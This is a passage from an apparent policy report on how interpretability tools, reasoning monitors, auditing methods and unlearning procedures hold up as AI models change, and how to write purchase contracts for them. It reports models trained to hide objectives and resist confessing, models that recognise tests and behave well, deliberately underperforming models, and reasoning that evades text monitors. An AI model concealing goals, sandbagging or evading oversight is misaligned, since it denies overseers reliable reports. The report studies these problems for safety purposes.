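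Diffusion language models are a bigger departure. They start from a masked passage and fill it in over many steps, several words at a time and in almost any order. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two of them, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on ordinary models of similar size. They describe moving SAEs to diffusion models as "not plug-and-play", because the usual recipe doesn't settle whether to collect activations at masked or unmasked positions, or whether to steer the whole passage at each step or only the parts still masked. Once they had made these choices, the SAEs reconstructed activations well and gave interpretable features. In deep layers, steering typically scored two to ten times higher than in the ordinary models. SAEs from Dream's base version also worked on its instruction-following version, except at the deepest of the six layers tested.

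In an ordinary model, swapping in the SAE's reconstruction makes predictions worse, so a small rise in loss is a common sign of a good SAE. In the early layers of the diffusion models, however, they found that the swap sometimes improved predictions. A contract whose acceptance test set a maximum rise in loss could have passed a poor SAE on such a layer.

### Monitors that read written reasoning

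A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning doesn't need to be refitted for each new model, which is probably why the monitoring experiment that METR repeated also worked on other companies' models. But such a monitor works only if developers choose to let their models reason in words.

Latent reasoning models feed their final activation straight back in as the next input instead of turning each intermediate result into a word. A text monitor therefore has no written reasoning to check, and refitting it won't help. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called on developers to preserve written reasoning so that people could keep monitoring it.

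Developers have a commercial motive to abandon written reasoning, since a model may write thousands of tokens for one question. So far, though, using fewer tokens has lowered accuracy. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models to use either written or latent reasoning. On arithmetic problems, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.4% with written reasoning, using about 30 tokens. With two latent methods, it scored 56.0% using 13 tokens (CODI) and 35.7% using 10 (Coconut).

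Even where models still reason in words, a monitor that reads those words can miss what the model leaves out. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic examined its internals and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

If developers do switch, tools that read activations could partly replace the text monitors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the expected steps of the calculation among the ten words closest to each internal vector. They found the complete sequence in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and less often when the answer was wrong. They also tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the expected steps, by guessing what a vector encoded and checking whether it changed as predicted when they altered the question. This worked for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. Auditors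 would rather it worked on the incorrect ones, because they are most interested in cases where a model does something unexpected.

Other researchers disagree about how readable these vectors are. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, concludes that they encode meaningful steps that researchers can steer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect, and concludes that its reasoning is "not semantically interpretable". Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results may explain part of the conflict. On logic problems, their models almost always gave the same answer without latent reasoning, so the vectors may have contributed very little to those answers. The evidence is too weak to promise a buyer that an internal tool could replace a text monitor.

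### Methods go out of favour

An audit method can lose support even if the models stay the same. In March 2025, seven months after Gemma Scope appeared, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give basic research on SAEs lower priority. Several of them had helped build Gemma Scope. They had used SAE features to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks not found in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect at this task. A detector using about 20 SAE features handled familiar examples but did clearly worse on the new tricks, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The probe needed only about 4,000 training prompts, so refitting it to a new model would take little work.

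Neel Nanda, a member of the team, also pointed to failures on other tasks, known flaws such as missing features, and how contrived most of the successes were. Other groups found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that simpler methods got similar results to SAEs on several tasks that had seemed to suit SAEs, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features used to build an artificial dataset.

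Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-request experiment was a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the probe. This seems right for audits, since a probe learns from labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and an auditor searching for an unknown objective has none. Smith and colleagues still saw a use for SAEs in exploring unexplained behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. A buyer who had ordered an SAE in 2024 could still have received one in 2026, but by then some auditors had switched to other tools.

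One of these is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs had taught the company a great deal but that their output was still complex and hard to interpret. The new tool produces ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Better reconstructions earn higher rewards. The text takes the place of the feature list z in an SAE. Once trained, the tools account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

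Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. However, the descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions.

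The method has worked on models of different generations, including Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on several open models. But each finished tool is tied to its model even more closely than an SAE is, because both halves start out as copies of that model, though the second keeps only the layers up to the one under study. A firm refitting the tool to a new model would need that model's weights and enough computing power to train a model of about the same size.

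### Audits with and without access to the internals

Refitting the tools may be unnecessary if an auditor can talk to the model instead. In the best-known test of auditing, run in 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that objective. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

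The experiment does not prove that tools for reading activations are essential. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had also done well in this exercise, and took this as a sign that training data is easier to understand by ordinary means than the team had realised. But outside auditors will often have no access to that data, and tools for reading activations may help them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents, those with natural language autoencoders found the root cause of its misbehaviour more effectively than those with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

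*AuditBench* compares the two approaches on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

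With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools made no use of activations. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the model under study:

| Added tool | What the model under study does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers in ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
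| Prefilling | Continues a reply whose first words the auditor has chosen | 51.6% |

SAEs added little overall, though they sometimes gave a useful lead. On one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, while prefilling with the helper's prompts raised them to 15.

The results varied greatly with how the model had learned its behaviour. When the team used documents and the weaker training against confession, tools that read or modify activations raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. All these models had the same architecture and started from the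 same weights. A tool could therefore pass a contract's test on one set of planted objectives and fail on another, even if developers never changed their architecture.

These figures should not settle the choice between the two approaches. They come mainly from one base model, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. The agent often failed to follow up evidence from its tools, so a more capable agent might get more out of SAEs. In another 2025 experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, auditors without access to model internals could not identify deliberately underperforming models.

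Model turnover also affects auditors who don't use activations. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling all need more control over the input than a normal chat window gives, and a developer could withdraw that control, as Anthropic withdrew the temperature setting. An auditor who relies on conversation may also miss bad behaviour if the model suspects a test and behaves well. Natural language autoencoders can sometimes detect this suspicion when the model doesn't state it. In Anthropic's tests, they detected it more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the team made the evaluations more realistic.

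### Which changes break which tools

No study here follows one tool through several generations of leading models, so the table below relies on evidence from smaller model changes and on how each tool works.

| What changes | Tools trained on activations | Monitors of written reasoning | Audits by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the same model | Often still work, but may miss what is new | Work if the text stays informative | Work unevenly, depending on the training |
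| New weights, same architecture | Need refitting | Need no refitting | Need no refitting |
| New architecture that keeps the residual stream | Need refitting, sometimes with new design choices | Need no refitting | Need no refitting |
| Reasoning in internal vectors | Partly work in small models | Stop working | Still work, but lose the written reasoning as evidence |
| Loss of access to activations | Stop working | Unaffected | Unaffected |
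| Narrower controls over the input | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected | Lose their best techniques |
| Models that recognise tests | May reveal the suspicion | Miss it if the model does not write it down | May wrongly clear the model |

Losing access to model internals may be a bigger danger to the foundation's 2029 audit tool than a new architecture. Researchers adapted their methods to recurrent and diffusion models fairly quickly, but anyone could download those models' weights. If the leading models of 2029 are closed and their developers refuse to share activations, the firm won't be able to refit its tool, even if its method would work on those models.

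## Whether unlearning methods carry over to new models

An unlearning firm delivers a model with altered weights, so its work loses most of its value when the developer replaces that model. The next model will have learned the same dangerous facts from its own training data, so somebody has to remove them again, and only the procedure can carry over. Researchers developed most of these procedures on dense transformers that answered questions straight away, and the procedures fail on newer kinds of model, sometimes in ways that an ordinary acceptance test would miss.

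### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a standard procedure from 2024, came out of a project to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A model that has lost this knowledge should score about 25%, the score expected from guessing. It should also do as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge.

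RMU needs some text to forget, such as virology papers, and some text to keep, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer picks one layer of the model and draws a random direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, which stays the same throughout. Training then adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over kept text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

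Here h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the same activation in an untouched copy of the model. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight given to the kept text.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A sentence about making anthrax has the activation (1, 2), which adds 25 + 36 = 61 to the first term. Training pushes this activation, and those of every other sentence in the forget text, towards (6, 8), so the later layers receive much the same meaningless input for all the dangerous text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this makes the model unsure of its next word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. A sentence about growing yeast has the activation (3, 1) in the original model,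 and the second term penalises any move away from it.

RMU assumes that somebody knows which layer to use and that all text passes through the same weights. The usual test of RMU also assumes that a model has lost the knowledge if it can no longer give the right answer.

### Finding the settings again

The layer and the value of c depend on the model. Dang and colleagues found that forgetting fails if the activations at the chosen layer are longer than c, which tends to happen in the middle and later layers. When they added noise to the activations of three dense models of similar size, the layers' sensitivity to it varied from model to model. Settings copied from an old model may therefore do very little in a new one. Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of the activations. It makes most layers usable and needs no extra computation, so this problem is fairly easy to fix.

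Other methods need retuning too. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven, not including RMU. Finding good settings took up to seven rounds, and the best settings transferred so poorly that a new model or dataset took another six. The training loss is little help because it keeps changing in the same direction while the test results improve and then get worse. A training run took 10 to 37 minutes on models of one to three billion parameters. Averaging the weights from a few runs made the search 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient.

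Tuning an unlearning method takes more compute on a larger model. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) used 50 trials to tune each method on a one-billion-parameter model. It then reused those settings on an eight-billion-parameter model and adjusted only the learning rate, because a full search at that size would have taken too much compute. A firm working on a leading commercial model would have to rely on its small-model settings across a much larger difference in size.

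### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the working can contain information that the answer leaves out. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two open reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Another model judged their reasoning traces on the WMDP questions, counting a trace as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. The researchers also developed R²MU, a variant that extends RMU's first term to reasoning traces and adds a term that keeps the activations steady on worked mathematics problems.

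| Model | WMDP accuracy | Traces that leak | Reasoning tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, after RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, after R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, after RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, after R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

Suppose a contract signed in 2024 had required a WMDP score below 32% and a loss of no more than six points on MMLU. RMU would have met both requirements on the 14-billion-parameter model. The buyer would have paid full price for a model that leaked in nearly a third of its traces and had lost 17 points on reasoning tests.

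In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) found a wider gap with a different kind of material. They taught an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model about invented authors, using examples that included reasoning traces, then tried to make it forget 1% of those authors. One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but did not target its reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, this method scored 0.92 for forgetting the answers and 0.08 for forgetting the reasoning. Training the model on reasoning that ends in uncertainty gave more balanced scores of 0.68 and 0.53, but these fell to 0.39 and 0.18 when the model had to forget 10% of the authors.

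The exact leak rates are uncertain. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) warns that other factors can confound measurements of what a reasoning model has retained. The judge used by Wang and colleagues also counted any relevant fact as a leak, possibly including fairly harmless ones. But these measurement problems are unlikely to fully explain such large gaps between answers and traces.

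R²MU did badly on another test, despite looking like a successful repair. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied it to the invented authors, and the model's reasoning collapsed on at least 95% of questions about the forgotten ones. In their example, the model repeats fragments of text and never reaches an answer. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues had measured reasoning on mathematics and science problems, where their extra term protects it. A buyer who wanted a polite refusal would have had to include it in the specification.

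Maccoby and Wang's own method does not change the weights. A small classifier reads the reasoning sentence by sentence. When it finds a leak, the system cuts the text off, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. In their tests this eliminated the collapse and nearly all the leaks. However, the knowledge is still in the weights, so a specification that required its removal would exclude the method. Like other monitors of written reasoning, the classifier would be useless on a model that reasoned in internal vectors.

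### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, training can reduce RMU's first term either by changing the experts that hold the dangerous knowledge or by changing the routing so that the forget text goes to other experts. According to *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), rerouting is easier because one small matrix controls the choice among all the experts in a layer. Training then damages experts that never held the knowledge instead of the ones that do.

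In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the problem when they tried RMU and three other methods on two mixtures of experts and two dense models. Even after tuning, the mixtures usually lost much more of their general ability than the dense models did. One of the methods, gradient ascent, trains a model to predict the forget text badly. It cut the MMLU score of Qwen1.5-MoE, a small mixture, from 60% to 34%. Freezing the routers did not help, and the score fell to 32%. A router's choice depends on the activations that reach it, and these change when training alters the experts in earlier layers.

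Their repair finds the expert that the forget text uses most, changes only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty if the router stops selecting that expert. Zhu and colleagues think one expert is too few because others also hold the knowledge. Their alternative, GRIP, blocks router updates that would change which experts process the kept text. They measure routing stability as the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning, divided by the number chosen at either time. If a passage used experts 1 to 4 before and 3 to 6 after, its stability is 2/6, or 0.33.

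With forgetting at about the same level in each case, the three versions of RMU compared as follows on the cybersecurity part of WMDP:

| Procedure | Accuracy on kept knowledge | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 35% | 0.43 |
| RMU with SEUF | 58% | 0.89 |
| RMU with GRIP | 65% | 0.96 |

GRIP takes 1.7 times as long to train. The dense models in earlier papers kept 70%, but they were different models, so this is only a rough comparison.

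*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation, which is that the kept text seldom passes through the experts that the forget text uses most, so those experts have little protection. The paper's method, TRACE, gives extra weight to the kept text that does reach them. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a standard method for dense models reduced the MMLU score to 23%, slightly worse than guessing. SEUF left it at 49% and TRACE at 58%, close to the original 60%. The researchers did not test RMU.

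Methods built for dense models can work on mixtures of experts, but only after substantial redesign. GRIP appeared in January 2026, nearly two years after WMDP, a delay that could just fit within a three-year delivery lag. The failure on mixtures of experts is also easier for a buyer to spot than the one in reasoning models. A drop in MMLU from 60% to 23% would fail almost any acceptance test, and the buyer would not pay the supplier. When the knowledge survives only in a model's reasoning, the tool passes a test that checks only answers, and the buyer pays for a tool that hasn't removed the knowledge.

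### Diffusion models and agents

It is too early to say how well RMU would work on diffusion language models. Researchers are developing unlearning methods specifically for these models, as in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026). With RMU, it would probably be difficult to choose which activations to work on, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders.

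Agents raise a different problem because they can look up information that unlearning removed from their weights. In one example from *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), a model has to complete Stephen King's nickname, "King of ...". After unlearning, it answers "Fantasy", but with a search tool it finds "Horror". After a second stage of training stops it from searching, it answers "abilia".

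Web search does not always restore the knowledge that unlearning removed. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six combinations of model and unlearning method. In all six, adding web search lowered scores on both forgotten and retained material, so the agents seem to have used it badly. Giving them a persistent memory, which carries information over from earlier work, did restore access to some of the forgotten knowledge. More capable agents will presumably search better. Li and colleagues say that much of the WMDP material on building biological agents covers things a low-skilled person could readily find online. If so, removing it from the weights of an AI agent with a browser offers limited protection, however well the method works.

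### How WMDP and TOFU age as acceptance tests

WMDP measures knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge. Publishing questions about the most dangerous material would itself help an attacker, so the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors, related topics and components. To check that this worked, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biosecurity questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. (The unlearning method in this check was CUT, a relative of RMU that pushes activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance.)

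They also explain that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together. Both claims have become weaker since 2024, because a reasoning model can score low and still reveal the knowledge in its trace, and newer models are much better at putting steps together.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes from research on privacy. It contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A tester first teaches the model about all the authors, then asks the supplier to remove what it learned about some of them. Because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, so the tester can check whether it now behaves as if it had never seen them. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried achieved this.

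Running the test requires permission to train the model, which the developer of a closed model may refuse. The test also gives little evidence of whether a method can remove a whole field such as virology, where dangerous facts are mixed with useful ones. CUT, for example, largely preserved college biology but badly damaged introductory virology. TOFU evaluates only answers, so Yoon and colleagues had to rebuild it for reasoning models 16 months after it appeared.

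By 2026, the forgetting half of WMDP had become fairly easy on small open models. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, all six methods, including those that ruined the model, lowered average accuracy to between 24% and 31%. A model that has lost all its knowledge also scores 25%, so the test is informative only alongside a good measure of what the model has kept.

The models in these experiments are also old. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports WMDP results for Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, and Li and colleagues had already used Yi-34B in 2024. Yang and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, the other model from the 2024 paper. Researchers have good reasons to use these models, since they need open weights, models that don't take much computing power to run experiments on, and results they can compare with earlier ones. But the scores are poor evidence about the leading models of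 2026, let alone those of 2029.

Even on one model, whether an unlearning method passes a test may depend on the format of the questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports tests of four methods, not including RMU, on two dense models. With each method, how much the models appeared to forget varied greatly with the format of the task. WMDP uses only multiple-choice questions. A buyer could reduce the risk of a misleading pass by mixing formats, scoring the reasoning as well as the answers, and requiring the supplier to repeat the procedure on a model it had not seen while developing the method. The last requirement would be the most useful for judging transfer, though it still covers only the kinds of model that exist at the time of the test.

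### Removing the knowledge before training

A developer can also filter dangerous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The filter works on documents and doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so the same one could prepare data for a dense transformer, a mixture of experts or a diffusion model. Filtering should also limit the gap between what a model reveals in its answers and in its reasoning, because a model cannot recall in its trace what it never learned, though a capable one might work some of it out.

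The filter will still need updating as scientists publish new findings. It also has to cover text written by other models. For example, the two reasoning models that Wang and colleagues used had been trained on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. A filter also can't control what agents find when they search the web.

Li and colleagues point out that users can restore the removed knowledge if the developer lets them train the model further, and they see unlearning as a way to remove it again before the model is deployed. Unlearning also lets a developer offer the altered model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security researchers. A developer that filtered the training data instead would have to train a second model on the full data, or teach the missing material afterwards to the version for approved users.

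Testing a filter is also harder. A buyer can cheaply check whether it catches documents that experts have labelled, but measuring its effect on a model requires training one model with the filter and one without. That is very expensive at the scale of a leading model, so the buyer would probably have to rely on tests on small models.

The main difficulty for an advance purchase commitment is timing. A filter has to be ready before training begins, whereas an unlearning firm can start work on a finished model. If several releases come out of one long training run, a filter that arrives a month late may miss all of them. A foundation that wanted the leading models of December 2029 to lack certain knowledge would therefore need the filter well before then, on a date that depends on the developers' training plans. It would also need the developers to agree to use the filter, which no outside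 supplier can promise.

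## What to specify: the artefact, the method, the function or the outcome

A foundation that wanted the AI models of 2029 to lack certain knowledge could order a data filter, an unlearning procedure or a finished model that fails certain questions. These orders have the same aim, but each fixes a different amount of the design years ahead. The buyer of an audit tool has the same choice, which largely determines whether the contract still makes sense after the models have changed.

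### Four ways to order an audit tool

The foundation could write its $200 million requirement at any of four levels:

- The artefact, a finished object for a named model: "A set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of model X, each accounting for at least 80% of the variation in that layer's activations."
- The method, a way of making such objects: "Software that trains a sparse autoencoder on any model whose activations it receives, and describes each feature in words."
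- The function, or what the tool does by whatever means: "Detects planted hidden objectives in the leading models at delivery, finding at least 90% of them and raising a false alarm on at most 5% of clean models."
- The outcome, or the benefit the buyer hopes for: "AI companies that use the tool have fewer undetected failures in use than they would have had without it."

The foundation's original order specified a function, finding planted objectives, to be tested on a single named model. The order could therefore go out of date almost as quickly as one for an artefact.

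### Four changes in the models

| Change | Artefact | Method | Function | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same architecture | Out of date | Holds, with refitting | Holds, with new test models | Holds |
| New architecture | Out of date | May need rewriting | Holds, but suppliers may fail | Holds |
| Developers withhold activations | Achievable only on an open model | Unusable on the leading models | Holds, but is harder to test | Holds if companies report failures |
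| Models recognise tests | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Answer key becomes unreliable | Holds |

A change of weights alone makes the artefact requirement fail, because the foundation still owes the full price for autoencoders that don't work on model X's successor. Under the method requirement, somebody can run the same software on the successor, and the main open question is who pays for the computing. Under the function requirement, the supplier refits the tool before delivery and the tester plants objectives in the new models. The outcome requirement doesn't refer to weights.

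With a new architecture, the artefact is just as useless, and a tool that meets the method requirement may not work well either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, for example, had to rethink the usual approach to sparse autoencoders for diffusion language models. Software ordered in 2026 might run on such a model, give poor results and still satisfy the contract. The function requirement still applies, but the supplier may need a new design at short notice and could end up with nothing to sell. The outcome requirement still needs no change.

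*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that British defence contracts let suppliers use a faster approval route when they have only retrained a model on fresh data, but treat a new architecture as a material change.

If developers stop sharing activations, the supplier can still build the artefact if model X has public weights, but nobody outside the companies can build one for the leading closed models. The software in the method requirement can't be used on those models either. The function requirement is less affected because it leaves the technique open, so a supplier could switch to auditing by conversation. But testing also requires access, because somebody has to train a hidden objective into a leading model. If its developer refuses, the tester must use open models instead. An outcome requirement would depend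 on companies reporting their own failures, which a company that withholds activations may be reluctant to do.

Models that recognise tests have no effect on the artefact requirement, since model X does not change. They have little effect on the method requirement, because the tester judges an autoencoder mainly by how well it rebuilds activations. They affect the function requirement more, because the tester needs an answer key and normally confirms it by watching each altered model act on its planted objective. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may hide the objective from the tester as well, and a supposedly clean model may have an objective that nobody planted. The outcome requirement avoids this problem because it is based on failures in ordinary use.

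Requiring a particular method can also exclude better ones. For example, a contract for sparse autoencoders would exclude natural language autoencoders. Method requirements also give firms a reason to lobby. In their review of the pneumococcal commitment, Kremer and colleagues warn that when products are close to market, firms may press hard for specifications that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'.

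### What the more general requirements cost

The requirements that last longest are also the hardest to test. This is a reason for the foundation not to pay only for outcomes, even though the outcome column has the fewest problems.

A tester can check the artefact fairly quickly by running text through model X and measuring how well the autoencoders rebuild its activations. Testing the function takes a large set of altered models. If the tester plants hidden objectives in 20 models and requires the tool to find at least 18, a tool that really finds 80% of hidden objectives has a 21% chance of passing, and one that finds 95% has an 8% chance of failing. With 200 models and a pass mark of 180, each of these mistakes would happen in fewer than one test in 500. But somebody would have to make 200 altered versions of leading models, more than three times as many as *AuditBench* has, and some clean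 ones to measure false alarms.

A tool that passes may still raise mostly false alarms in practice. If 1 in 100 real models has a hidden objective, out of 10,000 models the tool would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 15% of its alarms would be right. A buyer who expects hidden objectives to be rare should therefore worry more about the false-alarm rate than the hit rate.

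Outcomes are harder still. Suppose the companies that use the tool would otherwise have an average of two serious failures a year between them, occurring at random. Even if the tool did nothing, they would have one failure or none in about 41% of years, so the foundation would need many years of data to tell whether the tool was working. Comparing these companies with others would not help much, because those that volunteer for audits are probably more careful to begin with. A company could also improve its record by looking less hard for failures.

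More general requirements also leave the supplier with more risk. Suppose a firm has an 80% chance of meeting the artefact requirement and a 40% chance of meeting the function requirement. The promise of $200 million is then worth an average of $160 million to the firm if the foundation specifies the artefact, and $80 million if it specifies the function. The foundation would have to promise $400 million to make the function requirement equally attractive. It would still pay $160 million on average, because it would pay twice as much half as often, and the tool it paid for would work on current models.

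But investors usually want extra compensation for risk, and part of this risk doesn't depend on the firm's skill, because no supplier can stop a developer from changing its models' architecture or closing off access. The foundation could take back some of the risk by arranging access to the models itself before it signs.

### Design and performance specifications

Engineers have long distinguished between design and performance specifications. In a design specification, the buyer sets out how to make the product, such as which steel to use and how thick it should be. In a performance specification, the buyer states what the product must do, such as carry a certain load. Requirements for the artefact or method are design specifications, and requirements for the function or outcome are performance specifications.

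In 1994 the US Defense Department set out to move from design requirements to performance requirements. Defense Secretary William Perry argued in a memorandum to the armed services, *Specifications & Standards* (1994), that the department needed better access to the latest commercial technology. A requirement full of military detail can exclude commercial products developed after it was written, which is close to the foundation's problem. According to the *Performance Requirements Study* (1999), the department rejected the "how-to" requirements that had been standard, and used briefings, handbooks and training courses to persuade its staff to accept the change.

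The Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* notes that the policy predates Perry, although many people believe it began with him. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the department had been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on military specifications, with only modest success. The 1994 reform at first left older contracts unchanged. Perry ordered changes to their management and manufacturing requirements in a later Department of Defense memorandum, because it was inefficient for one factory to run several systems for the same purpose.

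Early designers of vaccine commitments also preferred to specify performance. The Center for Global Development proposed a specification "in terms of outputs", and the pneumococcal profile allowed other vaccine technologies. But vaccine buyers can rely on clinical trials, and an army can measure the range of a radio it orders. A foundation that orders an audit tool has to pay to develop the test as well as the tool.

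### Close and distant products

How precisely a buyer can describe a product depends partly on how close it is to completion. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) distinguishes technologically close products, for which firms have done most of the research, from technologically distant ones, which have yet to be invented. With a close product, the donor can examine the candidates and write requirements that only good ones meet. With a distant product, nobody can write a complete contract, so a useless product may qualify. If the donor interprets the requirements very strictly to prevent this, firms will stay away for fear of losing their investment.

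In their model, a larger fund doesn't necessarily help. Let F be the size of the fund, R the cost of the research and π the profit from selling a useful product, apart from the fund. Let β be the share the firm gets when it bargains with the donor. The firm can skip the research and make a useless product at no cost, and the contract is too vague to exclude it. The money sits in a locked account, so even the donor gains by accepting the useless product and splitting the fund with the firm. The firm's profits are:

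useful product: π + βF − R

useless product: βF

The fund pays a firm the same amount whether its product is useful or useless. The firm therefore does the research needed for a useful product only if the research costs (R) are no more than the extra money that product earns outside the fund (π), however large the fund (F) is. For example, if a $200 million fund is split equally so that the firm receives $100 million, π is $10 million and R is $60 million, the firm earns $50 million from the useful product after research costs and $100 million from the useless one.

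Kremer and colleagues' remedy is a small copayment by the country that receives the vaccine, which they call a "kill switch". The country won't pay for a useless vaccine, so a useless vaccine now earns nothing, while a useful one still earns about $50 million. They give the switch to the country because the donor would be tempted to renegotiate.

The foundation could copy this by making AI companies pay part of the price. A company would not pay for autoencoders that fit a model it had already retired, so the foundation would get some of the benefit of an outcome requirement without measuring outcomes. But an AI company may prefer an audit that finds nothing, whereas a health ministry wants a vaccine that works. The copayment would be more informative if it came from someone who loses money when an audit misses a fault, such as an insurer or a business that relies on the model.

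Kremer and colleagues expect the features of close products, those that need little further research from the supplier, to be more predictable. Among AI safety tools, sparse autoencoders for a 2026 model are a close product. Google DeepMind has already built them for two generations of Gemma, so the foundation could describe exactly what it wanted. The description could still be worthless by delivery, because people may no longer be using the model.

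### Three research programmes

Three government programmes show how requirements at different levels have fared. All three paid for research as it was done, so they offer little evidence about whether a firm would invest its own money on the basis of such a requirement.

In 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for its explainable AI (XAI) programme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) described the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions and needs to understand the reasons for them. The requirement was somewhere between a function and an outcome. Teams could use any technique, and DARPA planned to measure whether explanations helped users predict what the system would do and perform their own tasks better.

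The planned tests were much more closely tied to the models of 2016. In one, a system would classify images, video and other data, and an analyst would decide which of its recommendations to follow. In the other, an operator would decide which missions to give a simulated drone. Teams would start with problems of their own and then compete on common ones set by an evaluator.

The organisers soon dropped the shared problems because they thought they would learn more from a wide range of problems. The evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its user studies, which involved about 12,700 participants in all. A group that was meant to build a computational model of explanation found this too difficult and produced descriptive models.

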